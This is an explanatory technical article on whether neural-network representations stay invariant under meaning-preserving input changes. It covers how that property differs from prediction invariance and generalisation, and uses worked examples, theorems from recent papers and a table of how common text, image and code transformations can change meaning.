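# Invariance of representations under meaning-preserving changes, and how it differs from the generalisation of a whole model

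## Encoders, heads and three different properties of a model

A neural network first turns its input into a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand, and then computes its answer from that list. The list is the network's internal representation of the input. Representation invariance means that the list stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone changes the input without changing its meaning, for example by rewording a sentence, mirroring a photograph of a dog or renaming the variables in a program.

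Invariance of a model's representations, invariance of its output and correctness of its answers are three different properties. Engineers often take the part of a network that produces representations and reuse it for a new task. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that any invariance in that part carries over to the new task. Yet most earlier work measured invariance only in the network's final output, as Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*.

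### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose a small text classifier sorts messages to an online shop into complaints and everything else. A customer writes "My parcel arrived two weeks late." This message is the input x. Another customer might have written "The package reached me a fortnight after it was due." This second message is T(x), where T is a meaning-preserving transformation, which changes the input but keeps its meaning the same by some stated standard. Here the standard is that both messages report the same delay.

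The classifier splits the message into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer is one stage of computation, which takes the vectors from the stage before, combines them using numbers fixed during training (the weights), and hands new vectors to the next stage. After the last layer the classifier averages the word vectors into a single one. Everything up to this point is the encoder, h, and the averaged vector is the representation, h(x). The remaining step is the head, c. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and answers "complaint" if the total is above zero. The whole model is therefore

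f(x) = c(h(x)).

Suppose the representation has only two entries and the head's weights are 2 and −1. If h(x) = (1.2, 0.3), the total is 2 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.1. If the paraphrase gives h(T(x)) = (0.8, 0.9), the total is 0.7. Both totals are above zero, so the model classifies both messages as complaints even though the vector has changed considerably. How stable the output looks also depends on whether we measure the label or the probability. The logistic function converts these totals into probabilities of 89% and 67%, so the model's confidence drops while the label stays the same.

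The person studying a model chooses where the encoder ends. In Kvinge and colleagues' example, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the encoder can be all the main processing blocks and the head the final classification step. One can also split the model earlier, and each split gives a different h and c for the same f, so a claim that "the model's representation is invariant" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), a study of hospital records, took representations from layers 2, 16, 31, 47 and 62 of a 62-layer language model, averaging the word vectors at each layer.

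In that study the researchers froze the language model, meaning they no longer changed its weights. They trained only a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen representation as input and predicts one property from it, in this case which of seven categories of diagnosis applied. The simplest probe is linear. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which concerns images of dividing cells, writes it as y = Wz, where z is the representation and W is a table of weights with one row for each class. The hospital study used a linear probe so that any success would reflect what was in the representation rather than the power of the probe. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) used more powerful probes, two-layer networks, on BERT, an early language model.

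Freezing the encoder also matters when training a probe. *Substance or Style* (2023), which probed representations of altered images, notes that training the two together would mix what the representation already contained with what the extra training added. A probe has the same form as a head, but the head produces the model's own answers. The experimenter adds a probe to study the representation, and the model runs the same without it.

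### Representation invariance, prediction invariance, generalisation

With the split in place, three properties that are easy to run together have separate definitions.

| Property | Definition | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Representation invariance | h(T(x)) = h(x), exactly or within a stated distance | The encoder and T |
| Prediction invariance | f(T(x)) = f(x) | The whole model and T |
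| Generalisation | The probability that f(x) = y, for inputs x outside the training data with correct answers y | The whole model, a distribution of data and the correct answers |

Exact equality of representations is rare in trained networks, so researchers usually accept approximate equality. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) treats two inputs as practically identical for a network if the distance between their vectors, divided by the length of the original vector, is below a small threshold. In the parcel example, the paraphrase moves the representation by about 0.72, which is 58% of the original vector's length of 1.24 and far too much to count as invariance. The definitions also cover every possible x, whereas an experiment covers only a sample, so Kvinge and colleagues define their measure as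 an average over a particular distribution of data, using a particular notion of distance. A model's users may care only about the inputs it will receive in practice.

Neither kind of invariance depends on whether the model's answer is correct. A classifier that labels both parcel messages "not a complaint" has perfect prediction invariance on that pair, even though both labels are wrong. Generalisation concerns accuracy on new inputs, whether from the same distribution as the training data or a different one, and does not involve T.

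Generalisation and invariance can look alike when the new inputs are transformed versions of old ones. Quiroga and colleagues describe a family of "accuracy-based" measures, such as plots of an image classifier's accuracy against the object's position or angle of rotation. A flat line on such a plot shows that accuracy is stable, but it is only an indirect measure of invariance, even for the model's answers. For example, a two-class model might get 90 of 100 images right, and 90 right again after rotation, but with a different ten wrong. The model has then changed its answer on twenty images without any change in accuracy.

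### The constant encoder

Representation invariance is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. An encoder can give every input the same vector k. Then h(T(x)) = h(x) = k whether T rewords a complaint, translates it into Finnish or replaces it with a recipe for soup. The head always receives k and gives the same answer, so prediction invariance is perfect too. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which that answer is correct. If half the messages are complaints, the classifier is right half the time, and a better head cannot help because k carries no information about the message.

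This problem also arises in practice. A common way to train an encoder without labels is to show it two altered versions of the same image and reduce the distance between their representations. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that the constant encoder is a perfect solution to this task when the training includes nothing to keep the representations of different images apart. Both versions get the same representation, so the distance between them is zero, the lowest value the training objective can take. Adding a second task, in which the model predicts the representation of a hidden part of the image from the visible part, does not help, because the model can always predict k and be right. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) calls the result "trivial collapse".

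Giakoumoglou and colleagues distinguish this from two milder failures. The representations may vary along only a few directions, making most of the vector's entries redundant. Or they may vary along many directions but still be of little use for identifying the object with a linear probe. Either failure can occur without the other, and a high invariance score would not reveal them.

The same difficulty can arise in real networks that are not constant. Kvinge and colleagues found that, by the standard mathematical definition, a network whose weights are still random can show more invariance than one that engineers built or trained for that purpose. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about comparing two networks. A constant model has every invariance that any other model has, but a non-constant model lacks some of the constant model's invariances.

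Invariance is therefore useful only if the encoder is also sensitive to changes of meaning. If an edit S changes the meaning, say from "two weeks late" to "two weeks early", then h(S(x)) should be clearly further from h(x) than h(T(x)) is. S changes one word and the paraphrase T changes nearly all of them, so an encoder that tracked only wording would put h(T(x)) further from h(x) instead.

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, build both requirements into one method. They take representations from a single layer of a frozen language model and record how far and in which direction they move under meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits. They then search for a set of directions along which meaning-preserving edits cause little movement, and a few of which can be combined to reconstruct the movement caused by meaning-changing edits. They call this set of directions invariant.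 The representation may still shift under a paraphrase, so their claim is weaker than h(T(x)) = h(x), and probably more realistic.

### Equivariance, and changes to the weights

A representation can also change under T in an orderly way. An encoder is equivariant to T if there is some second transformation T′, acting on representations, such that

h(T(x)) = T′(h(x))

for every x. Transforming the input and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying T′. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) puts this as the function "commuting" with the transformation. Quiroga and colleagues give the example of a network in which rotating the image slides the internal pattern sideways, by an amount that depends on the angle. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

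Whether an invariant or an equivariant encoder is preferable depends on the task. Rotating a picture does not change whether it contains a dog, but a program that draws a box around the dog must move the box when the picture is rotated. An equivariant encoder keeps the information about orientation that an invariant encoder discards.

Under this definition, any encoder that gives every input a different representation is trivially equivariant, because one can always construct a T′ by working back from the representation to the input, applying T and encoding again. Equivariance is therefore informative only when T′ is simple, such as a rotation or a fixed shift. Quiroga and colleagues note that researchers looking for T′ have had to assume its form in advance. Invariance is easier to measure because it does not require finding a T′.

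All of these definitions hold the weights fixed and vary the input. Changing the weights can also change representations without changing the model's answers. In the parcel classifier, suppose we multiply the second entry of every representation by ten and divide the head's second weight by ten. Every total stays the same, so f is the same function. But h(x) is now (1.2, 3) and h(T(x)) is (0.8, 9), so the paraphrase moves the representation by 186% of its length, up from 58%.

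Large language models permit changes of this kind, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The attention mechanism compares a "query" vector for one word with a "key" vector for another. If one transforms all the queries by any invertible matrix, and all the keys by a matching matrix that cancels it, the standard form of the mechanism gives the same output. They argue that a quantity which differs between two such settings of the weights describes the particular weights and not the function the model computes. Exact representation invariance passes this test because equal vectors stay equal under any such change, but invariance within a distance of 0.1 fails it because the change can alter distances. The problem arises for distances measured between queries or between keys, but this change does not affect the main stream of vectors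 that runs from layer to layer.

### What authors mean by "robustness"

Much of the literature discusses these properties as "robustness", a word that covers all three. The term can also refer to how well a network tolerates changes to its weights, as in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021).

"Robustness" most often means accuracy. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) observes that evaluations mainly treat robustness as ordinary generalisation and score it by task performance. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single term, the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. The framework is now under revision. Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Transformations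 Across Categories*, also use "robustness" for accurate recognition of transformed objects, but they keep "invariance" for the representation. This distinction let them ask whether invariance produces robustness, and they found that it does not always do so.

Nanda and colleagues use "representational robustness" to mean representation invariance. They require a robust model as a whole to give outputs that are both correct and consistent, and they describe high representation invariance as necessary but not sufficient for this. Strictly speaking, "necessary" is too strong, because Kvinge and colleagues prove that a model's outputs can be invariant when its encoder is not.

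The meaning of "generalisation" has also begun to change. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for stability under rewording, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question would score perfectly on consistency.

Below, generalisation means accuracy on inputs outside the training data, and prediction invariance means stability of the answer, even if a study calls it something else. The word "robustness" appears only where a study uses it, along with the property that study measured.

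## What predictions can and cannot show about a representation

If an encoder h gives an input x and its paraphrase T(x) exactly the same vector, every head gives the same output for both, because h(T(x)) = h(x) implies c(h(T(x))) = c(h(x)) for any head c. This includes the model's own head, any probe, and any head that someone trains later for another task. For language models that pick words partly at random, f(x) has to mean the probabilities of the possible next words, since two runs on the same input can produce different text.

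A changed answer therefore proves a changed representation. If the parcel classifier calls the first message a complaint and its paraphrase not a complaint, we know that h(T(x)) differs from h(x) without looking inside the model. An unchanged answer proves only that both representations get the same label. The classifier's head turns a pair of numbers into one of two labels, so infinitely many vectors share each label, and the paraphrase may have moved the representation from any vector with that label to any other.

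### When a small movement is small enough

h(T(x)) is rarely exactly equal to h(x), and closeness alone does not guarantee that the model gives the same answer for both inputs. A guarantee also requires two facts about the head, which can be illustrated with a linear head.

Let the head compute a score s(z) = w·z + b from a representation z, and answer according to whether the score is above or below zero. Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·z means multiplying the entries of w and z in pairs and adding up the results. Write δ = h(T(x)) − h(x) for the movement that the transformation causes. The constant cancels, and the score changes by

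s(h(T(x))) − s(h(x)) = w·δ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never larger in size than ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, the length of w times the length of δ. The label can change only if the score reaches zero, which takes a change at least as large as the original score. The size of that score is the margin. So the label is certain to stay the same if

‖δ‖ < |s(h(x))| / ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from h(x) to the boundary where the head's prediction changes. Using the bound requires knowing the margin and the head's sensitivity, ‖w‖. With several classes, the head compares scores in pairs, so w becomes the difference between the predicted class's weights and another class's, and the safe distance is the distance to the nearest boundary. For a non-linear head, ‖w‖ is replaced by the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance.

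In the parcel example the weights were 2 and −1, so ‖w‖ is 2.24. The original score was 2.1, so the safe distance is 2.1/2.24 = 0.94. The paraphrase moved the representation by 0.72, so the label had to stay the same, and we can know this without computing the second score. But the bound is only a sufficient condition. After the rescaling described earlier, in which the second entry grows tenfold and its weight shrinks tenfold, the safe distance is 1.05 and the paraphrase moves the vector by 6.01. The bound no longer guarantees that the label stays the same, although the model computes exactly the same function.

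The bound is cautious because it assumes the worst direction of movement. For example, a head with w = (1, 0) reads only the sign of the first coordinate. If T moves a representation from (2, 0) to (2, 5), the vector moves by two and a half times its original length. The cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, called their cosine similarity, is 4 / (2 × √29) = 0.37, whereas vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1. The head's answer stays the same because the first coordinate is still 2.

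If T moves another representation from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5), the answer flips, even though the cosine similarity is 24.99 / 25.01 = 0.999 and the vector has moved by only 4% of its length. This vector started 0.1 from the boundary and moved straight across it, while the one that started at (2, 0) moved entirely in a direction that does not affect the head's output. Distance and cosine similarity treat all directions alike, so they can rate a change that flips the answer as smaller than one that leaves it the same.

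Scores give somewhat more information than labels. Rearranging the inequality gives ‖δ‖ ≥ |change in score| / ‖w‖, so a change in the score gives a minimum for how far the representation moved. In the parcel example, the score fell by 1.4, so the representation moved at least 0.63; the actual distance was 0.72. The change in score doesn't give a maximum, because the representation can also move in directions that don't affect the score.

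### The fibre criterion

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a model's predictions alone settle a question about its representation.

Each pair (h, c) in a permitted class, for instance all networks of a certain design, produces one predictor, f(x) = c(h(x)), but many pairs may produce the same predictor. The fibre of f is the set of all permitted pairs that produce f. (Sevetlidis counts two predictors as the same if they differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero.) Predictions determine a property of the representation if and only if, within every fibre, the property is the same for all pairs.

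To prove this, first suppose that all pairs in each fibre agree on the property. Then we can assign the property to f itself by looking up its value for any pair that produces f. Conversely, suppose that some rule determines the property from f alone. Two pairs with the same f must then have the same value, because the rule receives the same input for both. So if the class contains two pairs with identical predictions, and only one of them has an invariant encoder, no amount of testing on predictions can establish invariance within that class. Accuracy gives even less information, since predictors that give different answers can be equally accurate.

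Counterexamples are easy to construct. Take any pair (h, c), compute some extra quantity q(x) from the input, append it to the representation, and let the new head ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u).

Then c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every input, so no prediction changes. In the parcel classifier, q(x) could be the number of words in the message. Even if the original encoder gave both messages the same vector, the new vectors would end in 6 for the first message and 10 for its paraphrase, so the new encoder would not be invariant to rewording. An appended coordinate can break equivariance in the same way, or make a nuisance such as the background of a photograph readable from the representation.

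The criterion can also give a positive result when the class of permitted pairs is narrower. Suppose every permitted head is injective, meaning that it always gives different outputs for different representations. Then f(T(x)) = f(x) implies h(T(x)) = h(x), and the two kinds of invariance coincide. A head that outputs a full set of scores can be injective, but one that outputs one of ten labels cannot be if the encoder produces more than ten different vectors.

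The last layer of a language model comes close to this ideal. It turns the final vector into a score for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, which has many more entries than the vector. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces. If the differences between the word pieces' weight vectors span the whole space, two inputs that give every word piece the same probability of coming next must have identical final vectors.

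In practice such a model will almost never meet that condition on two different prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard text-generating model gives every prompt its own final vector, with probability one over the random starting weights. They treat the distance between two prompts' vectors as a smooth function of the weights, which is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligibly small set of weights. They rule out the first case by giving one setting of the weights for which the vectors differ, then show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six language models. The proof does not cover models with rounded weights or non-smooth components.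 *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from the final vectors to the output probabilities.

A paraphrase changes both the final vector and the probabilities at least slightly, even when the most likely next word stays the same. Exact invariance is therefore only a theoretical reference point for language models.

### Hand-built examples and trained models

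Sevetlidis also applied the appending construction to trained networks, including an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier had a 512-entry representation and 93.1% accuracy. Sevetlidis appended 128 entries from a separate network trained to encode how the image had been altered, but the class head still used only the original 512. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the alteration (mirroring, a colour shift, cropping or rotation) rose from 0.595 to 0.791, while no predicted class changed. Appending 128 random numbers instead left the probe's accuracy at 0.594, so the extra length of the vector does not explain the gain.

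The representation's average movement, as a share of the vector's length, also rose by 0.154 for colour shifts and by 0.054 for rotation. Appending a colour histogram, a count of how much of each colour the image contains, lowered the figure for rotation by 0.037. Rotating a photograph hardly changes its colours, so the histogram probably lengthened the vector without adding much movement. Adding information to an encoder can therefore make it look more invariant.

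Sevetlidis built these examples by hand to illustrate the theorem. The predictions could not have changed, because the head does not use the added entries, and those entries contained exactly the information the probe tested for. The results show that the construction affects common measurements, but not how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

A second experiment used models that had learned their own representations. Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the nuisance is the background, which shows either water or land. Sevetlidis trained the same type of network in five ways, with ten random starts each:

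- ordinary training, which only minimises the prediction error
- a bottleneck, which restricts the size of the representation
- a variational bottleneck, which penalises the information that the representation keeps about the image
- an invariance penalty, which penalises movement when someone alters the image
- contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label.

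For each of the last four methods, Sevetlidis selected the version whose accuracy and error on held-out data came closest to those of ordinary training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Background probe | Movement under image changes | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 0.387 ± 0.098 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% | 0.278 ± 0.096 | 1.9 |
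| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% | 0.444 ± 0.133 | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% | 0.326 ± 0.098 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% | 0.361 ± 0.089 | 18.7 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of directions along which the representations vary. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the ten starts.

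Models within 1.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy thus had representations that varied along as few as about 2 directions or as many as about 36. The evidence on invariance itself is weaker. The average movement ranged from 0.278 to 0.444, but results varied enough between random starts that the methods overlap. The bottleneck does not target invariance, but it reduced movement more than the penalty that does.

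The experiment also matched only accuracy, not individual answers. The comparison therefore supports the claim that accuracy does not determine the representation, but it does not meet the fibre criterion, which requires the predictor to be held fixed.

### Whether training rules such cases out

Sevetlidis accepts that invariance could be inferred from predictions if the permitted pairs of encoder and head were restricted, or if training reliably selected one pair from each fibre. But someone has to show that the restriction or the selection removes the counterexamples. Nobody appends word counts to a real network. Engineers fix the size of the representation in advance, and training adjusts the encoder and the head together, so the networks in use may contain nothing for the head to ignore, but this would also have to be shown.

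For ordinary classifiers, counting dimensions suggests that unchanged predictions do not imply an unchanged representation. A linear head with ten outputs and a 512-entry input can respond to movement in at most ten independent directions, so it ignores at least 502 others. Training could leave the representations with no variation along those directions, but it did not in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Before anyone appended anything, its representations had an effective rank of 15.9, so they varied along at least 16 directions, more than the head can respond to. The gap is wider in the Waterbirds models with ordinary training, whose effective rank averaged 35.7 in a task with two classes. A meaning-preserving change could therefore move the representation along ignored directions, though these ranks don't prove that it does. Sevetlidis also found pairs of trained models that agreed on about 98%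 of their answers and still had measurably different representations.

The reply is much stronger for the last layer of a language model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models whose scores for each possible next word match on every input compared. Write g(x) and g*(x) for the two models' final vectors, and W and W* for the tables of weights that turn them into scores. Then W g(x) = W* g*(x). Lee and Kondor make three assumptions: both models' final vectors have d entries; the vectors g(x) span all d dimensions; and both weight tables have rank d, so every direction in the final vectors affects the scores.

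The derivation then runs as follows. Choose d word pieces whose weight vectors in the first model are linearly independent, and collect them into a square table L. Under the assumptions, the same word pieces have linearly independent weight vectors in the second model, which form a square table V. Equal scores mean that V g*(x) = L g(x), and since V is invertible,

g*(x) = V⁻¹L g(x).

So the same invertible matrix, V⁻¹L, converts every vector of the first model into the corresponding vector of the second. If the heads also add a constant to each score, the conversion may include a fixed shift, which makes it an affine map. The case of the ignored coordinate cannot arise here, because a head that ignores a direction has rank below d.

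If a representation is exactly invariant under T in one such model, it is also exactly invariant in the other. If G is the conversion table, the movement caused by T in the second model is G times the movement in the first, because any fixed shift cancels. Since G is invertible, one movement is zero exactly when the other is. Cosine similarity, however, can differ between the models. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.37. Dividing the second entry of each vector by ten, and multiplying the head's weights on that entry by ten to compensate, raises the similarity to 0.97. Instead adding 100 to both entries of the original vectors, and adjusting the head's constants to compensate, raises it to 0.9997. Every score is the same in all three versions, so a representation can meet a threshold such as "cosine above 0.95" in one model and miss it in another with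 the same behaviour.

Some other changes of coordinates preserve cosine values. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) considers rotations and reflections of an inner layer's representation, which preserve all lengths and angles and can be undone by the next layer's weights. Lee and Kondor's theorem applies only to the final layer, and they expect that earlier layers may obey looser or only approximate symmetries.

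Separately trained models also almost never give identical scores on every input, but Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of the result. If the two models' scores differ by ε on average (as a root mean square), the second model's vectors match a linear conversion of the first's to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's head stretches any direction. If paraphrases leave the first model's vectors fixed, they can move the second's by at most 2ε/σ on average, provided the comparison includes each input and its paraphrase. If some direction in the second model's vectors barely affects its scores, σ is tiny and the bound is too large to be of much use.

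The result depends on comparing scores, but researchers more often compare probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models whose divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. Both models give the same answers probabilities close to 1. Making the weight vectors longer pushes the probabilities further towards 0 and 1, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations stay as different as they were. The researchers saw a similar pattern in models trained on CIFAR-10.

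A later paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small divergence does limit the difference in scores if no word piece's probability falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is too loose to help. The squared difference in scores can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 word pieces, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The paper also reports that, in practice, a small model trained to reproduce a larger model's probabilities can match its predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the larger model.

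### What different training pressures select

These results describe which representations are possible, but the reply was about which ones training selects. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) addresses that question in a setting simple enough to solve completely, a two-layer linear network. The network computes W₂W₁x, and its representation is h(x) = W₁x. The paper describes every choice of weights that reaches the lowest possible training error.

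Most of these choices place almost no constraint on the representation. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels or ignores them. In one example, Braun and colleagues chose weights that keep the network's answers optimal while its representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

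They then asked which requirements on the network would remove this freedom, and found that resistance to noise in the weights does, while low error on a second, unseen dataset and resistance to random noise in the inputs do not. The latter two depend on the product W₂W₁, not on how it is split between the two layers. With suitably scaled weight noise, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X is the table of training inputs, so the most resistant networks have the smallest representations and head weights. On the training inputs, these networks' representations are unique up to a rotation or reflection, which fixes all distances and cosine values.

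Prediction invariance and representation invariance coincide in a closely related family, the solutions with the smallest total weights. These solutions have the form W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the task's input–output relations, V and U hold the corresponding input and output directions, and R is an arbitrary rotation into the hidden layer. Two inputs get the same prediction exactly when Vᵀx is the same for both, which is also exactly when they get the same representation. The head is therefore injective on the encoder's outputs.

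Common training practices favour small weights, and Braun and colleagues consider their results compatible with the view that gradient descent has a built-in bias towards them. They do not show that it reaches the smallest-weight solution in any particular network. A complete description of the solutions is not feasible for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, but they show that the freedom persists there. One can add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which play the same role as the ignored coordinate. On images of handwritten digits, networks enlarged in this way had the same test error as the originals but lost accuracy faster when noise disturbed the weights.

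The reply therefore succeeds only where someone can show that, after training, the representation contains nothing that the head ignores. This has been proved for small linear networks with minimal weights, but the effective ranks in Sevetlidis's experiments suggest that the classifiers' representations do contain information the head ignores.

### One word's vector is not the whole representation

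The argument that equal representations give equal answers also requires h(x) to contain everything the rest of the model uses. This requirement is easy to break by accident with transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's state at a middle layer is a table with one row, a vector, for each word or word piece in the text. Studies often extract only the last row, but the next layer's attention updates that row using the rows before it, and the layers above do the same.

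A model's prediction can change even when the vector a researcher extracts from it stays the same. Suppose a text has two positions and the researcher extracts the last row. That row is (1, 0) both before and after a transformation, but the row before it changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1). If the next layer adds the average of the two rows to the last one, the result is (1.5, 0.5) for the original text and (1.5, −0.5) for the transformed text. A head whose prediction depends on the sign of the second entry will then give different answers for the two texts.

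Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the last row alone determines the next word only at the final layer. At a middle layer, the h that fits the definition f(x) = c(h(x)) is therefore the whole table. Even at the final layer, the last row determines only one word. To produce the word after that, the model uses information stored at the earlier positions in every layer, so two prompts with the same final vector could still lead to different continuations.

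If the representation is the whole table, a six-word message and its ten-word paraphrase cannot have equal representations, because their tables have different numbers of rows. Researchers usually avoid this problem by averaging the rows, as the hospital-records study did. In the parcel classifier, the average is the representation, because it is the head's only input. At a middle layer of a transformer, the researcher computes the average, but the model does not use it. The stability of that average may be informative, but equal averages at that layer do not guarantee equal answers.

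### When a robust model needs an invariant representation

Nanda and colleagues offer their claim that a robust model needs high representation invariance as an intuition, not a theorem. The move from (2, 0) to (2, 5) is a counterexample, because the representation changes greatly while the model may be both correct and consistent. The scores from a linear head with weight table W stay the same only if Wδ = 0, meaning that the transformation moves the representation only in directions that don't affect the scores. The labels can stay the same even if the scores shift, as long as the same label still scores highest.

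The claim becomes true if the head ignores nothing in the representation. It then holds for linear networks with the smallest possible weights. It also holds for the final vector of a language model that satisfies Lee and Kondor's assumptions, if "robust" means that the probabilities are identical.

It also becomes true if predictions must be robust under every possible head. Whenever h(x) and h(T(x)) differ, a linear head can separate them, with w equal to their difference and the boundary halfway between them. This stricter standard suits an encoder released for others to build on, because its makers cannot know which directions future heads will use. In the example, the move from (2, 0) to (2, 5) did not change the original model's prediction, but it would change the output of a new head trained to detect whether the second coordinate exceeds 2.5.

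## Which changes to an input preserve its meaning

So far we have assumed that the transformation T preserves meaning. This still has to be established, and whether it is true depends on what counts as the same meaning. "My parcel arrived two weeks late" and "My parcel arrived three weeks late" report different facts, so strictly they are not paraphrases. But both are complaints, so a shop that only wants to sort its messages can treat them as equivalent.

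The choice of standard matters more for representations than for answers, because a standard that suits a test of answers can be far too loose for a test of representations. Suppose T may replace any complaint with any other complaint. The shop wants its classifier to give the same answer before and after, so prediction invariance is a sensible goal. But requiring h(T(x)) = h(x) would force the encoder to give every complaint the same vector. That vector would lose details such as the length of the delay and the name of the product, so a new head would have no information from which to estimate each refund.

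| Standard | Who or what decides | Cost of checking | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | People who compare the two inputs | Paid time for every pair | People disagree, and they overlook small changes |
| The task's label | The correct answer in the dataset | Little, if the old answer clearly still applies | Different meanings can share a label |
| The speaker's intent | The person who produced the input | High, and often nobody can ask | Observers misread irony and indirect requests |
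| Formal equivalence | A proof from the rules of the language | High once per rewrite, then almost nothing | It covers only what the rules count as behaviour |
| Another network's representation | The distance between that network's vectors | Computing time | It copies the other network's blind spots |

### Readers, labels and intentions

Human judgement is the usual standard for text, and it depends heavily on context. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same thing only if the club was not a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are interchangeable when the listener knows the dog, but may not be if the listener dislikes chihuahuas and is fond of other dogs. Wahle argues that models should express uncertainty where people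 disagree about such pairs. An invariance test doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because each pair is either included or left out.

Judging changes by the task's label avoids most of these arguments. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) alter the questions in standard tests of language models, and count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. By this standard, a misspelt question has the same meaning as the original. They acknowledge that a model may split the two versions into completely different word pieces, but argue that this doesn't matter to a user who expects the same answer.

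Similar wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to have the same intent. Wahle's example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is formally a question about ability but works as a request. A customer who writes "Wonderful, only two weeks late this time" is literally complimenting the shop, but is probably being sarcastic. Only the customer knows for certain, and annotators who see the message without its history have to guess.

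### Common changes and how they fail

| Medium | Change | A case where it changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Synonym | "Delayed" can replace "late", but not in "my late husband" |
| Text | Paraphrase | "Arrived two weeks late" becomes "took two weeks to arrive" |
| Text | Passive voice | "Everyone here speaks two languages" becomes "Two languages are spoken by everyone here", which suggests the same two |
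| Text | Translation | English "you" becomes French "tu" or "vous", which adds a degree of familiarity |
| Text | Typo | "Has not arrived" becomes "has now arrived" |
| Image | Shift | The object leaves the frame |
| Image | Rotation | A 6 becomes a 9 |
| Image | Mirroring | A chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side |
| Image | Lighting or colour | An unripe tomato looks ripe |
| Code | Renaming variables | A Python function's callers pass an argument by its old name |
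| Code | Rewriting a loop | The loop skips the step that advances its counter |
| Code | Adding dead code | The new variable reuses a name that the program needs |

Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the input and on the size of the change. Rotating an image of a digit by 10 degrees leaves it readable, but rotating it by 180 degrees swaps 6 and 9 while leaving 0 and 8 unchanged. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after any rotation, though the rotation matters if the task is to identify which way up the dog was. Writing a word across the photograph is harder to classify, because the word becomes part of what the picture shows.

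### Proving that two programs are the same

Code allows the strictest standard, under which two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

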